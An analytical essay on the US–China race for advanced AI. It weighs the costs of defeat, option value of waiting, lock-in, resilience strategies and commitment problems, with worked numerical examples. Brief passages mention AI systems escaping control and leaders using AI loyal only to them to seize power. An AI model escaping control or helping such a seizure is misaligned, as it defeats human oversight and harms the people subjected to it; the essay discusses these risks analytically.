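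A commenter on the forum post *Alignment to Evil* makes the same point about a single all-powerful ruler: even slight concern for other people could do them a lot of good if the ruler only had to tell an AI to provide for them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after AI, says that a little redistribution might let even the poor "live like kings". It also quotes a best case in which the world resembles a more unequal, more static and much richer Norway.

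But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government shares the revenue with its own voters. Governments are far less generous to foreigners. Rich democracies gave about a third of 1% of their national income as foreign aid in 2024, while they typically spend around a fifth of GDP on social programmes at home. A victor with 100 units would give the losers about 20 at the domestic rate, but only about 0.3 at the foreign aid rate. If the losers had no other income, 0.3 would be less than a third of today's living standard. How much they received could depend more on whether the victor saw them as fellow citizens than on how rich it was.

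Those rates are only a rough guide, because taxpayers have never been a hundred times richer than people are today. The losers might also keep productive land and industries. But a victor that felt insecure might keep them poor even if it wished them no harm, because wealth can help a former rival rebuild its power. A victor that hated them might pay to make their lives worse.

### How past victors behaved

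How well the losers lived has often depended more on the victor's aims than on its wealth or form of government. After 1945 the United States rewrote Japan's political system and kept military bases there, but it wanted a prosperous ally against communism. The occupation was far milder than many Japanese had expected. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and became one of the richest countries in the world.

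Germany's treatment of Poland shows how much worse defeat can be. The Nazi leadership wanted the land for German settlers and regarded Jews and Slavs as inferior. Around a sixth of Poland's pre-war population died under the occupation, including about three million Jews. In South West Africa, German troops drove the Herero into the desert and later held survivors in camps, where many more died. Common estimates are that the campaign killed more than half of the Herero, perhaps as many as 80%.

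The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the harm AI might do to society is the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous peoples. People can lose their institutions, skills and standing because a stronger society has no use for them, even if that society doesn't intend to kill them.

Famous cases show how wide the range of outcomes is, but we can't use them to estimate how likely each outcome would be. Historians write more about atrocities and remarkable recoveries than about dull occupations. The victors in these cases were also constrained by other powers that could oppose them and by their dependence on human soldiers and workers. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might face neither constraint.

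### Life under prosperous autocracies

People can report being satisfied with their lives in countries where they can't choose their government. In Gallup's surveys for 2022 to 2024, people rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was about 6.8 in the United Arab Emirates, 6.7 in the United States and 5.9 in China. Taiwan, which is democratic and shares much of China's culture, scored 6.7. But Taiwan is also much richer than China, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of democracy.

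These figures suggest that living in comfort under a rival's rule could be closer to ordinary life than to death. They are weaker evidence about life after defeat, since respondents may be afraid to criticise their government, and many residents of the Emirates are foreigners who chose to move there. People may also resent a foreign ruler more than a domestic one. Hong Kong remains several times richer per person than mainland China, but many residents emigrated after Beijing tightened its control.

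### What people risked to escape

The risks people take to leave a country are another measure of how bad life there is. Between 1961 and 1989, about 5,000 people escaped across the Berlin Wall and roughly 100 died trying. Many others failed and went to prison, so the risk of death per attempt was probably below 2%.

Someone who accepts a 2% risk of death to reach the West values life in the East at no more than 98% of life in the West. For a person with 40 years left to live, that difference is worth at least about ten months of life. It could be much larger, because escapers also risked prison and some would have accepted a much higher risk of death.

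Most East Germans never made such an attempt. Between 1949 and 1961, before the Wall, people could leave through Berlin with much less danger, and about 2.7 million did, or roughly one in seven. Those who stayed may have valued their homes and families more than freedom, or believed in the system. Their decision to stay makes it hard to argue that most of them considered life under Soviet domination nearly as bad as death.

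The evidence from North Korea is more disturbing but harder to interpret. Its people have perhaps a thirtieth of South Korea's income per person, and tens of thousands are political prisoners. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South, out of a population of around 26 million. That small share doesn't show contentment, because the state guards the border, punishes the families of people who flee, and may execute those whom China sends back. Nobody knows how many died trying to escape, so we can't work out how much risk people accepted when they fled.

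In both cases there was somewhere else to go. If a rival dominated the whole world, its subjects would have no refuge and no freer country to compare their lives with.

### What a Chinese victory might be like

People who say China must not win the race often mean different things by a Chinese victory. China might conquer or control other countries. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system. Or its government might only become impossible to overthrow, which would be terrible for Chinese dissidents but would not necessarily change how Americans live.

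Those who doubt that China would try to rule distant countries point to its past behaviour. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. It hasn't fought a major war since invading Vietnam in 1979, and its leaders rarely claim that other countries should adopt China's institutions.

Critics reply that a weaker country may be peaceful only because it lacks the means to expand. A European who looked at America's small army in 1895 would not have foreseen its overseas empire a few years later. China has also fought several of its neighbours, claims Taiwan and broke its promises to Hong Kong. Its record is therefore fairly good evidence of how it treats people it already controls, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

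In online debates about AI, some people who favour an American lead expect average welfare under Chinese dominance to be fairly high. They argue that rulers repress people mainly out of fear of losing power. If everyone knew that rebellion was impossible, and small drones could disable anyone who turned violent, the government might tolerate more speech and protest. Superintelligent planning could also prevent economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions starved.

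On this optimistic view, most of the loss would come in the distant future. Open societies have been better at noticing moral mistakes and at extending moral concern to more people and animals. A future under one party might be pleasant for most of its inhabitants and still miss most of the value that a freer civilisation could have created.

That loss matters a great deal to people who care about everyone who might ever live, but much less to a government concerned with its present citizens, who might lose little or even gain compared with today. People can also fare well on average while minorities are treated terribly. The optimists expect persecution to affect only a small share of future people, partly because minorities may assimilate or be vastly outnumbered, but forced assimilation is itself one of the harms being considered.

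The prediction that a secure regime would relax its control is also doubtful. Established autocracies have seldom given it up voluntarily, and AI would make it easier to enforce loyalty as well as to prevent violence. Even if the regime allowed free speech, that freedom would be worth less if nothing people said could change how the state treated them.

The forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* begins with a question from someone who is a citizen of neither China nor the United States. One commenter predicts that China would share AI's wealth more fairly, arguing that American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich and that the Communist Party keeps its billionaires under control. Another answers that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", has resisted large payments to households, and thinks hardship builds character. This commenter credits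 Xi with campaigns against poverty and inequality, but sees the treatment of the Uyghurs as a bad sign of how he would use greater power.

American voters could also change their government while AI was transforming the economy. If AI destroyed most jobs, they might demand a generous basic income, whereas Chinese citizens would have to hope their leaders chose to provide one. Courts, journalists and independent organisations give Americans other ways to correct mistakes. This ability to correct mistakes is probably the best argument in the discussion for preferring an American victory, provided those institutions survive the change.

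By June 2026 some participants in these debates had become less sure that a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. They stressed that the United States had also used AI for war and surveillance, and that its government had clashed with Anthropic over limits on such uses. Given how America distributes its wealth now, they doubted it would share far greater wealth equally. They still tended to prefer an American victory, but thought the difference too small to justify a dangerous race.

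Sceptics of that view replied that the current administration is temporary and that elections could replace it. That is a good reply only if elections would still matter after one government had gained control of superintelligence.

### An American victory as others might see it

Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States would use a victory to remove them from power. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's strategy seems to require the United States either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also describes a stronger position, that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists.

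Chinese leaders could reasonably expect American dominance to ruin them, even if it were good for most Chinese people. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Communist Party. A dissident or a Uyghur detainee might welcome an American victory that a party official would risk a great deal to prevent. Since officials decide whether China races, the country may have reason to race even if a rival threatens only its leaders.

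Ordinary Chinese people would have reason to worry too. American victories have had very different results. Japan became rich and democratic after 1945, while the invasion of Iraq in 2003 removed a brutal dictator but led to years of violence in which hundreds of thousands of people died. Someone in Shanghai who already has a tolerable life might not want to risk an outcome like Iraq's.

Nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China, so they would be under another country's power whichever of the two won. Their living standards would depend on the winner's generosity, and they would share the risk of a catastrophe. According to Gallup polling, more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each superpower's leadership.

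Promises made to American citizens may not protect people in third countries. Amodei's clearest limits on democracies' use of AI concern mass surveillance and propaganda at home. Those limits could exclude foreigners, as many protections in American law do. A citizen of a third country might still prefer American dominance to a rival's because the United States has a free press and open politics, but would have good reason to prefer a settlement that left neither power dominant.

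Americans could lose even if their country won the race, because a domestic power could subjugate them, as Katzke and Futerman warn. Forethought describes how a head of state or the leaders of an AI project might use AI systems loyal only to them to seize power, first in the leading country and then perhaps over the rest of the world. Americans and Chinese would then both depend on the goodwill of a very small group. This possibility narrows the gap between victory and defeat for ordinary citizens.

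### How the loser's living standard changes the decision

In the running example, a settlement gives each side 50 and victory gives 100. The next table shows how the choice changes when defeat leaves people with 20, 1 or 0.1 times today's consumption. It uses log utility and the combined curve, which follows log utility below today's living standard and γ = 2 above it.

The first pair of figures is the minimum chance of winning a state needs before it should give up a secure settlement, ignoring catastrophe. The second pair applies when the rival will race regardless and holding back would mean defeat. If racing lowers the chance of defeat by ten percentage points, and those points are split between victory and human extinction, the second pair shows how many of the ten could go to extinction before racing stopped being worthwhile.

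| What defeat leaves people with | Chance of winning needed to reject a settlement (log; combined) | Points out of ten that could be extinction (log; combined) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times today's consumption | 57%; 75% | 1.5; 0.06 |
| 20 times, but without freedom | 78%; 99.4% | 2.9; 2.2 |
| Today's consumption | 85%; 99.0% | 4.3; 1.4 |
| A tenth of today's consumption | 90%; 99.7% | 6.5; 4.7 |

The row without freedom assumes that people would give up a quarter of the value of an average American life today to stay free. On the combined curve, no amount of wealth makes up for that loss.

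A harsher defeat strengthens the case for a secure settlement, because a failed bid for victory leaves the loser worse off. If no settlement is available, a harsher defeat strengthens the case for racing. With the combined curve, a state facing a generous rival should accept almost no added risk of extinction to avoid defeat. If defeat would cut consumption to a tenth of today's level, racing would still be worthwhile even if nearly half of the defeats it avoided became extinctions instead.

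No government could know which row applied, so it would have to weight each row by its probability. Suppose the rival would probably leave people free and 20 times richer, but had a 10% chance of killing them all. On the combined curve, the acceptable number of extinctions would rise from 0.06 out of ten to about 1.1, not far below the figure for a defeat that left everyone with today's consumption. So a government could expect its rival to be generous and still take a substantial risk to avoid losing, if it couldn't rule out a massacre.

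## Whether a loss would be permanent and what waiting is worth

How much a state should risk to avoid defeat depends partly on how long the loss would last, since an occupation can end but a massacre can't be undone. Permanence also matters when weighing a catastrophe, because a war that people could recover from is a smaller loss than extinction. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, at first to decide what to do with wild land. They found that when more information is still arriving, waiting can be worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected utilities suggests.

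### The value of keeping a choice open

Later work builds on a model from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, but land preserved in the first period can still be developed in the second. Nobody knows until the second period which use will be worth more.

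Let P be the future benefit of preserving the land and D the future benefit of developing it. Someone who waits and learns can pick the better use in each case, so they can expect E[max(P, D)], the average of the larger benefit. Someone who ignores the chance to learn picks the use with the higher average, which is worth max(E[P], E[D]). The difference between the two is the quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

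The value of learning the facts before choosing can't be negative, because a person who knows them can always make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain benefits with their averages. The French economist Claude Henry showed independently in 1974 that this favours whichever option is irreversible.

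The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that waiting adds quasi-option value only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose success with advanced AI has a utility of 100, today's situation 70 and catastrophe 0. The risk of catastrophe is either 0% or 40%, with equal probability, and a period of research would reveal which. Once a state has built the AI, it can't return to today's situation.

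If the state builds now, it faces an average risk of 20%, so building is worth 80. This is more than the 70 it has without building, so a comparison that ignored waiting would favor building now. But if the state waits to learn the risk, it can build if the risk is 0% and get 100. If the risk is 40%, building would be worth only 60, so the state keeps its 70. Waiting is worth the average of 100 and 70, which is 85. That is 5 more than building now, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

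Learning is valuable only if it might change the decision. If the possible risks were 0% and 20%, building would be worth at least 80, so the state would build regardless of what it learned. If they were 0% and 80%, building now would be worth 60 and waiting would still be worth 85. The research also has to be good enough to find the problem. If it would detect the 40% risk only half the time, the quasi-option value would fall from 5 to 2.5.

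Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $200 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net gain of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money. The firm loses a year's sales but avoids building a factory that wouldn't recover its cost. Economists call the ability to wait a real option because it resembles a financial option, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so a small expected profit isn't enough reason to build now.

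Fisher argued that quasi-option value and the value of a real option are formally the same. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) shows that they can differ. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds for someone who waits anyway, whereas real option value, as Dixit and Pindyck define it, is the net gain from waiting. Suppose that in the AI example, waiting reduces the payoff by 2 units because people die of diseases that AI could have cured. Waiting is then worth 83 with learning and 78 without, so the quasi-option value is still 5, but the net gain from waiting rather than building now is only 3. A state in a race should base its decision on the net gain.

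### A rival who may win during the wait

Go back to the case where waiting costs nothing, and suppose a rival has a chance h of winning in the meantime, which would leave the state with 20. Building at once would shut the rival out. Waiting is better only when

(1 − h) × 85 + h × 20 > 80,

which means that h must be below 5/65, or 7.7%. A fairly small chance of defeat is enough to cancel the value of learning.

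The highest chance of losing at which waiting is worthwhile depends on how well the losers would live. If defeat left people no worse off than today, at 70, that limit would be 33%. If defeat were as bad as a catastrophe, the limit would be 5.9%. If the victor shared enough to leave the losers with 80, waiting would be worthwhile however likely the state was to lose.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) examines how rivalry affects waiting when two firms can invest in research for the same patent. Because the patent's value fluctuates, a firm with no competitors should wait for a good moment to invest. Under Weeds's formula, with an interest rate of 5% and no upward trend in the patent's value, that firm should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost if the patent's value typically moves by 20% a year, and about 3.3 times if it moves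 by 40%.

Competition can destroy this patience. If the first firm to invest took everything immediately, two identical firms would each try to move just before the other, until both were willing to invest as soon as the project was expected to break even. In Weeds's model, the first firm gains only a head start, because research takes an unpredictable time to succeed. Either one firm then invests early to pre-empt the other, which reduces the value of waiting, or both hold back even longer than a lone firm would, because each knows that starting would make its rival start too.

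The second pattern would be good news for an AI race, but it requires each side to notice when the other starts and to have time to respond. A secret project, or a lead too large to close, would remove that protection. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of coming first in AI is so great that states would pre-empt rather than wait, as in Tan's race model. In the example, a state with no rival to fear should refuse to build at any risk above 30%, because it would rather keep its 70. If it were certain that its rival was about to win and leave it with 20, it should build at any risk below 80%.

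### When both choices are irreversible

In the land problem, only development is irreversible. In an AI race, waiting can also close off choices, so quasi-option value isn't automatically a reason for restraint.

Waiting is valuable in the example because a catastrophe would be permanent. If survivors could rebuild, so that a catastrophe was worth 30, building would be worth 72 even at a 40% risk, which is better than today's 70. The state would build no matter what it learned from the research, so the research would be pointless.

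A lost lead has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival never dominates anyone, but the state gives up its lead by waiting and can't regain it. If success after the wait is worth less than 90, rather than 100, waiting is worth less than 80 and the state should build now. If the race has no finish line, as Anthropic has remarked, the state may be able to catch up later and would then lose less by pausing.

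The length of subordination matters too. Suppose people under the rival have 20 for as long as its rule lasts and return to 70 afterwards. If its rule has a constant yearly chance e of ending, and people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, defeat is worth

70 − 50 × ρ/(ρ + e).

The table shows the chance of defeat at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Average length of the rival's rule | Future discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 0.1% a year |
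|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19% | 32% |
| 50 years | 11% | 29% |
| 200 years | 8.6% | 21% |
| For ever | 7.7% | 7.7% |

For a government that discounts at 3%, two centuries of foreign rule are almost as bad as an eternity.

Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a paper for RAND, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks to people anywhere should first limit which strategies are permissible. Leaders may put their own citizens first only within that limit. On this view, a state may not reduce its own risk of subordination by putting everyone else in serious danger. Leaders would still have to decide how much risk is too much, since restraint also leaves some chance of catastrophe if the rival carries on.

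### Learning from time or from use

How long to wait depends on where knowledge about AI's dangers comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that this knowledge comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

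Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. With harms of one to five times a sector's output, the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Adoption in every sector takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

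In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters less by comparison. Where the harm would be smaller than the sector's output, however, faster growth speeds up adoption. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes from irreversibility and the chance to learn.

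This model has no rival, and adding one would make a 40-year wait hard to defend. A rival with a 1% chance each year of gaining a decisive advantage would have a one-in-three chance over 40 years. But Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of AI across the economy, not its development. A state could stay close to the frontier while keeping AI out of power grids or weapons until it knew more.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls learning that comes with time alone "lab learning" and points out that some harms appear only when many people use a technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test and still change how millions of people behave. In the paper's two-period model, wider use in the first period makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered.

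Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is dangerous, does harm of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society can't learn whether AI is dangerous, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If society can learn by using AI and withdraw it later, that limit rises to 39%, because society can keep using AI if the trial shows it is safe. The kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe wouldn't change the first-period decision, since the information would arrive whether or not anyone used AI.

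The two accounts differ less if adoption is irreversible. At a 20% chance of harm, irreversibility means that a planner who learns through use should introduce AI in about 70% of the economy at first instead of all of it. At a 27% chance, a planner who would otherwise refuse AI altogether should try it in a little under half of the economy because of what they could learn from using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might help people learn, though it might also raise the risk. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that society would survive, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone, but people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as Amodei did from the attack on Hugging Face. Learning from such failures is a reason to use AI widely where people can withdraw it, but it is little reason to build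 a system that nobody could switch off.

Gans also recommends funding several AI designs, because by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be too far ahead for a safer one to replace it. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs drove the choice of reactor. A race makes this kind of lock-in more likely because it rewards whichever design advances fastest.

### How domination has ended in the past

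Empires and dictatorships have usually ended, though often too late for the people they harmed. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan fell after losing wars. Economic failure weakened the Soviet Union, and mass protests brought down its allies in Eastern Europe after about 45 years of Soviet domination. Some dictatorships became less brutal after a ruler died. The economist Bryan Caplan, in extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's.

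This record is less comforting than it looks. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine and two successions. Many indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia still live in states that settlers founded on their land, and Carthage never regained its independence after Rome destroyed it. Foreign rule can also end because the conquered people have been absorbed, which should not count as a recovery. Still, domination has more often lasted decades or a few centuries than forever, so the middle rows of the table are the natural starting point.

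In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) treats a lasting totalitarian regime as a possible global catastrophe and asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. He argues that "succession is the key to longevity". Potential successors need to know about the outside world, or the state will fall behind its rivals, but contact with freer and richer countries can make them lose faith in the system. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan claims that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation wasn't ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin would have held on in Gorbachev's place. This leaves out the economic decline that persuaded many Soviet leaders to attempt reform, but the two explanations are compatible, since a more brutal leader might have let the economy keep declining.

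### Whether AI could close the exits

Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of leadership succession, and the main political danger is movement towards a world government. A state that ruled everyone would have no competitors to keep up with and no other country that could make it look bad. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds two conditions from Caplan's work: better surveillance and ways to control people's behaviour. AI might provide both and also make revolt harder.

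In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that advanced technology could remove most of the sources of change. Rulers might stop ageing or govern as digital copies of people. Population turnover could slow or stop, so no new generation would arrive with different values. Governments could monitor far more of what happens, and natural disasters would disrupt them less.

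In the 2022 report *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that a loss could be permanent. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets its instructions, but digital systems can keep several copies of anything important and restore any copy that changes. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error between checks, and the system follows the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a trillion.

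An institution could store an instruction exactly and still face disputes about how it applies to a new situation. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could also preserve AI systems that understood the original goals, and consult them when a dispute arose. Their argument assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If the victor can't do that, its attempt to entrench itself would probably end in loss of control, a catastrophe for everyone rather than a lasting dictatorship.

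Competition between societies may be the hardest source of change to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. Karnofsky thinks this rivalry might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of centuries of progress within months, if great powers divided up territory and enforced the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack. He calls lock-in one of the weak points of his wider argument that this century is important, and says he is far from confident about it.

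He also argues that lock-in is worth worrying about even if it is unlikely at any given time, because an open society can become locked in at any point and then can't change back. If the chance of lock-in were 1% every decade, the cumulative chance would pass one half after about 690 years. It could stay lower if the world learned to reduce the yearly risk over time.

Sceptics can cite *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, which says that a regime would need several unlikely steps to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. If there were three steps, each with a 30% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be under 3%. But anyone deciding how bad it would be to lose to a dominant rival has already assumed the first step, and the chance of the other two would be 9%. Some critics add that no biological species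 stays the same for ever, so evolution would eventually change both rulers and subjects. That might take thousands of generations, too long to help the people who lost the race.

Much of this debate is about extremely long periods, and a state that discounts the future at 3% doesn't need to settle it. Such a state should mostly ask whether AI could extend a typical period of domination from 50 years to 200. That would take much less than perfect error correction. Loyal machines, close surveillance and a ruler who lived to 150 might be enough. On the table's figures, the longer period would lower the acceptable chance of defeat only slightly, from 11% to 8.6%. Permanence matters much more to people who discount the future very little, but they should also worry most about extinction, the only outcome that is certain to be permanent.

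### Riding out the transition

A state could try to keep its options open without winning the race or stopping it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, gave a country less reason to strike first because it could survive a first strike and retaliate.

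Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and adapt its defences as a rival's AI-enabled weapons changed, but it wouldn't try to restrict the pace of AI. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to "maximize decisionmakers' long-term options".

In the example, this means making defeat either less likely or less terrible. Suppose the rival has a 15% chance of winning during the wait. Waiting is then worth about 75 and building now is worth 80, so the state should build now. If better defences halved the rival's chance, waiting would be worth slightly more than 80. It would be worth about the same if the rival's chance stayed at 15% but defences raised the value of defeat from 20 to 55, for instance by letting the state keep its independence after falling behind.

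Resilience is in tension with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The threat works only if projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the newsletter Geopolitics of AGI, rejects threats of preventive war and relies on restraint, assurance and resilience, much as Rideout does. Hardened data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to stop a project that was about to go badly wrong.

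Rideout would work best if AI's military advantages arrived gradually, giving defenders time to adapt. If a few months' lead were decisive, ordinary defences might all fail. A rival might also struggle to tell defensive AI from preparations for an attack. But a state can start on most of these measures on its own, without trusting its rival to keep a promise.

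## Which choice has the higher floor when a promised share may fail

A state can protect its own data centres without asking anyone, but to get a share of what a rival's AI produces, it has to rely on a promise. Most of the arithmetic so far has treated the settlement of 50 as certain, which makes restraint look safer than it is.

A cautious way to choose between two gambles is to compare only their worst possible outcomes, or floors, and take the gamble with the higher floor. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

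### The worst outcomes on each side

| If the state races | If the state settles or holds back |
|---|---|
| Its own AI, or its rival's, escapes control | The rival's AI escapes control |
| The race leads to a ruinous war | The rival builds advanced AI in secret and wins |
| The rival wins anyway | The rival grows dominant and stops paying the promised share |

Racing and restraint could each end in a catastrophe that kills everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome, the two choices have the same floor and maximin ranks them equally. The floors are also equal for someone who thinks life under the rival would be worse than death, since either choice could lead to that. Restraint has the higher floor only if the agreement stops everyone from building dangerous AI.

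Maximin also ignores probability. A settlement with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has the same floor as a race with a one-in-three chance, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. So a state has to consider how likely the promise is to fail, as well as what it would have left if that happened.

### How often a settlement can fail

Take log utility and count today's living standard as 0. Death is then −6, the settlement is worth 3.91 and victory 4.61. Suppose a race brings a 60% chance of victory, a 30% chance of a defeat that leaves people with today's consumption, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Its value is

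0.6 × 4.61 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = 2.16.

If the settlement fails with probability f, and failure also leaves people with today's consumption, the settlement is worth 3.91 × (1 − f). That is more than 2.16 as long as f is below about 45%. If a failed settlement brings its own 10% risk of catastrophe, because the rival is now building AI in haste, f must stay below 39%.

The next table gives the highest failure rate at which the settlement is still the better choice, for different levels of what the losers would have. A broken promise is assumed to leave them as badly off as defeat in a race. The combined curve follows log utility below today's consumption and γ = 2 above it.

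| What losers have | Log utility | Log utility, failure adds 10% catastrophe risk | Combined curve | Combined curve, failure adds 10% catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times today's consumption | 93% | 47% | any | 97% |
| Today's consumption | 45% | 39% | any | 62% |
| A tenth of today's | 39% | 37% | 51% | 46% |
| A life as bad as death | 36% | 36% | 40% | 40% |

A harsher fate for the losers makes both a broken promise and defeat in the race worse, so the limit falls less than one might expect. In the bottom row, the race ends terribly 40% of the time, and a state should settle if the settlement would fail at least slightly less often than that. "Any" means that the state should settle even if the settlement is sure to fail. On the combined curve, victory adds only about 1 unit to an ordinary life and death takes away 6, so this race is slightly worse than carrying on as today.

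How much risk of failure a racer should accept in a settlement also depends on its odds of winning. With log utility, a front-runner with an 80% chance of victory, a 15% chance of defeat and a 5% chance of catastrophe should reject a settlement that would fail more than 13% of the time. A clear leader will therefore be much harder to satisfy than either of two equal rivals.

A broken promise can leave a state better or worse off than losing the race would. If the state had dismantled its AI programme to comply, a broken promise might leave it with a tenth of today's consumption, while losing a race would have left it with all of today's consumption. The limit in the original example would then fall from 45% to 28%. If the state had instead kept enough strength to hold on to five times today's consumption, the limit would rise to 76%. Reducing the harm from a broken promise can therefore help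 as much as making one less likely.

### Why a stronger party might not keep its word

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be some peaceful deal both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the answer is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise restraint to keep its rival from attacking before then. But once it is stronger, it can demand and get better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The rival can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe the promise.

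In Fearon's model, a declining state can attack even when neither side is malicious and each knows exactly what the other wants. It attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. An American pledge to share AI's benefits with China after winning could fail in the same way, even if the officials who made it were sincere.

In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more. They fought and lost more land than he had first asked for, but kept their independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year.

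People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep promises without a court, because a cheat loses future business. Fearon's example of two gunslingers helps explain why this may not work in a race for advanced AI. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Threatening to stop cooperating next time doesn't protect them, since the victim of a betrayal may be dead. A decisive advantage in AI could likewise leave the betrayed side unable to punish the cheat.

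Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be before no promise can prevent a war. Let d be the fraction of everything at stake that a war would destroy, and Δ the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning one. If both sides are patient, the deal breaks down when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough to break a peaceful deal. If AI took a state from even odds to certain victory, a rise of 50 points, a deal could hold only if war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the run-up to it carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

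Avoiding war wouldn't secure the promised share either. Suppose one side is now certain to win any war, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units in the running example. The stronger side could get 80 by fighting, so it has no reason to accept less. The weaker side might keep up to 20 if it can make the final offer, or nothing if the stronger side can. In either case the weaker side doesn't get the promised 50, and what it keeps depends on how much damage it could still do.

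That is why nuclear weapons matter to the loser's floor. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues, against Aschenbrenner's view, that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, with no chance to test the whole operation. The threatened state could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide warheads inside the attacker's territory. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons still make it very dangerous to invade.

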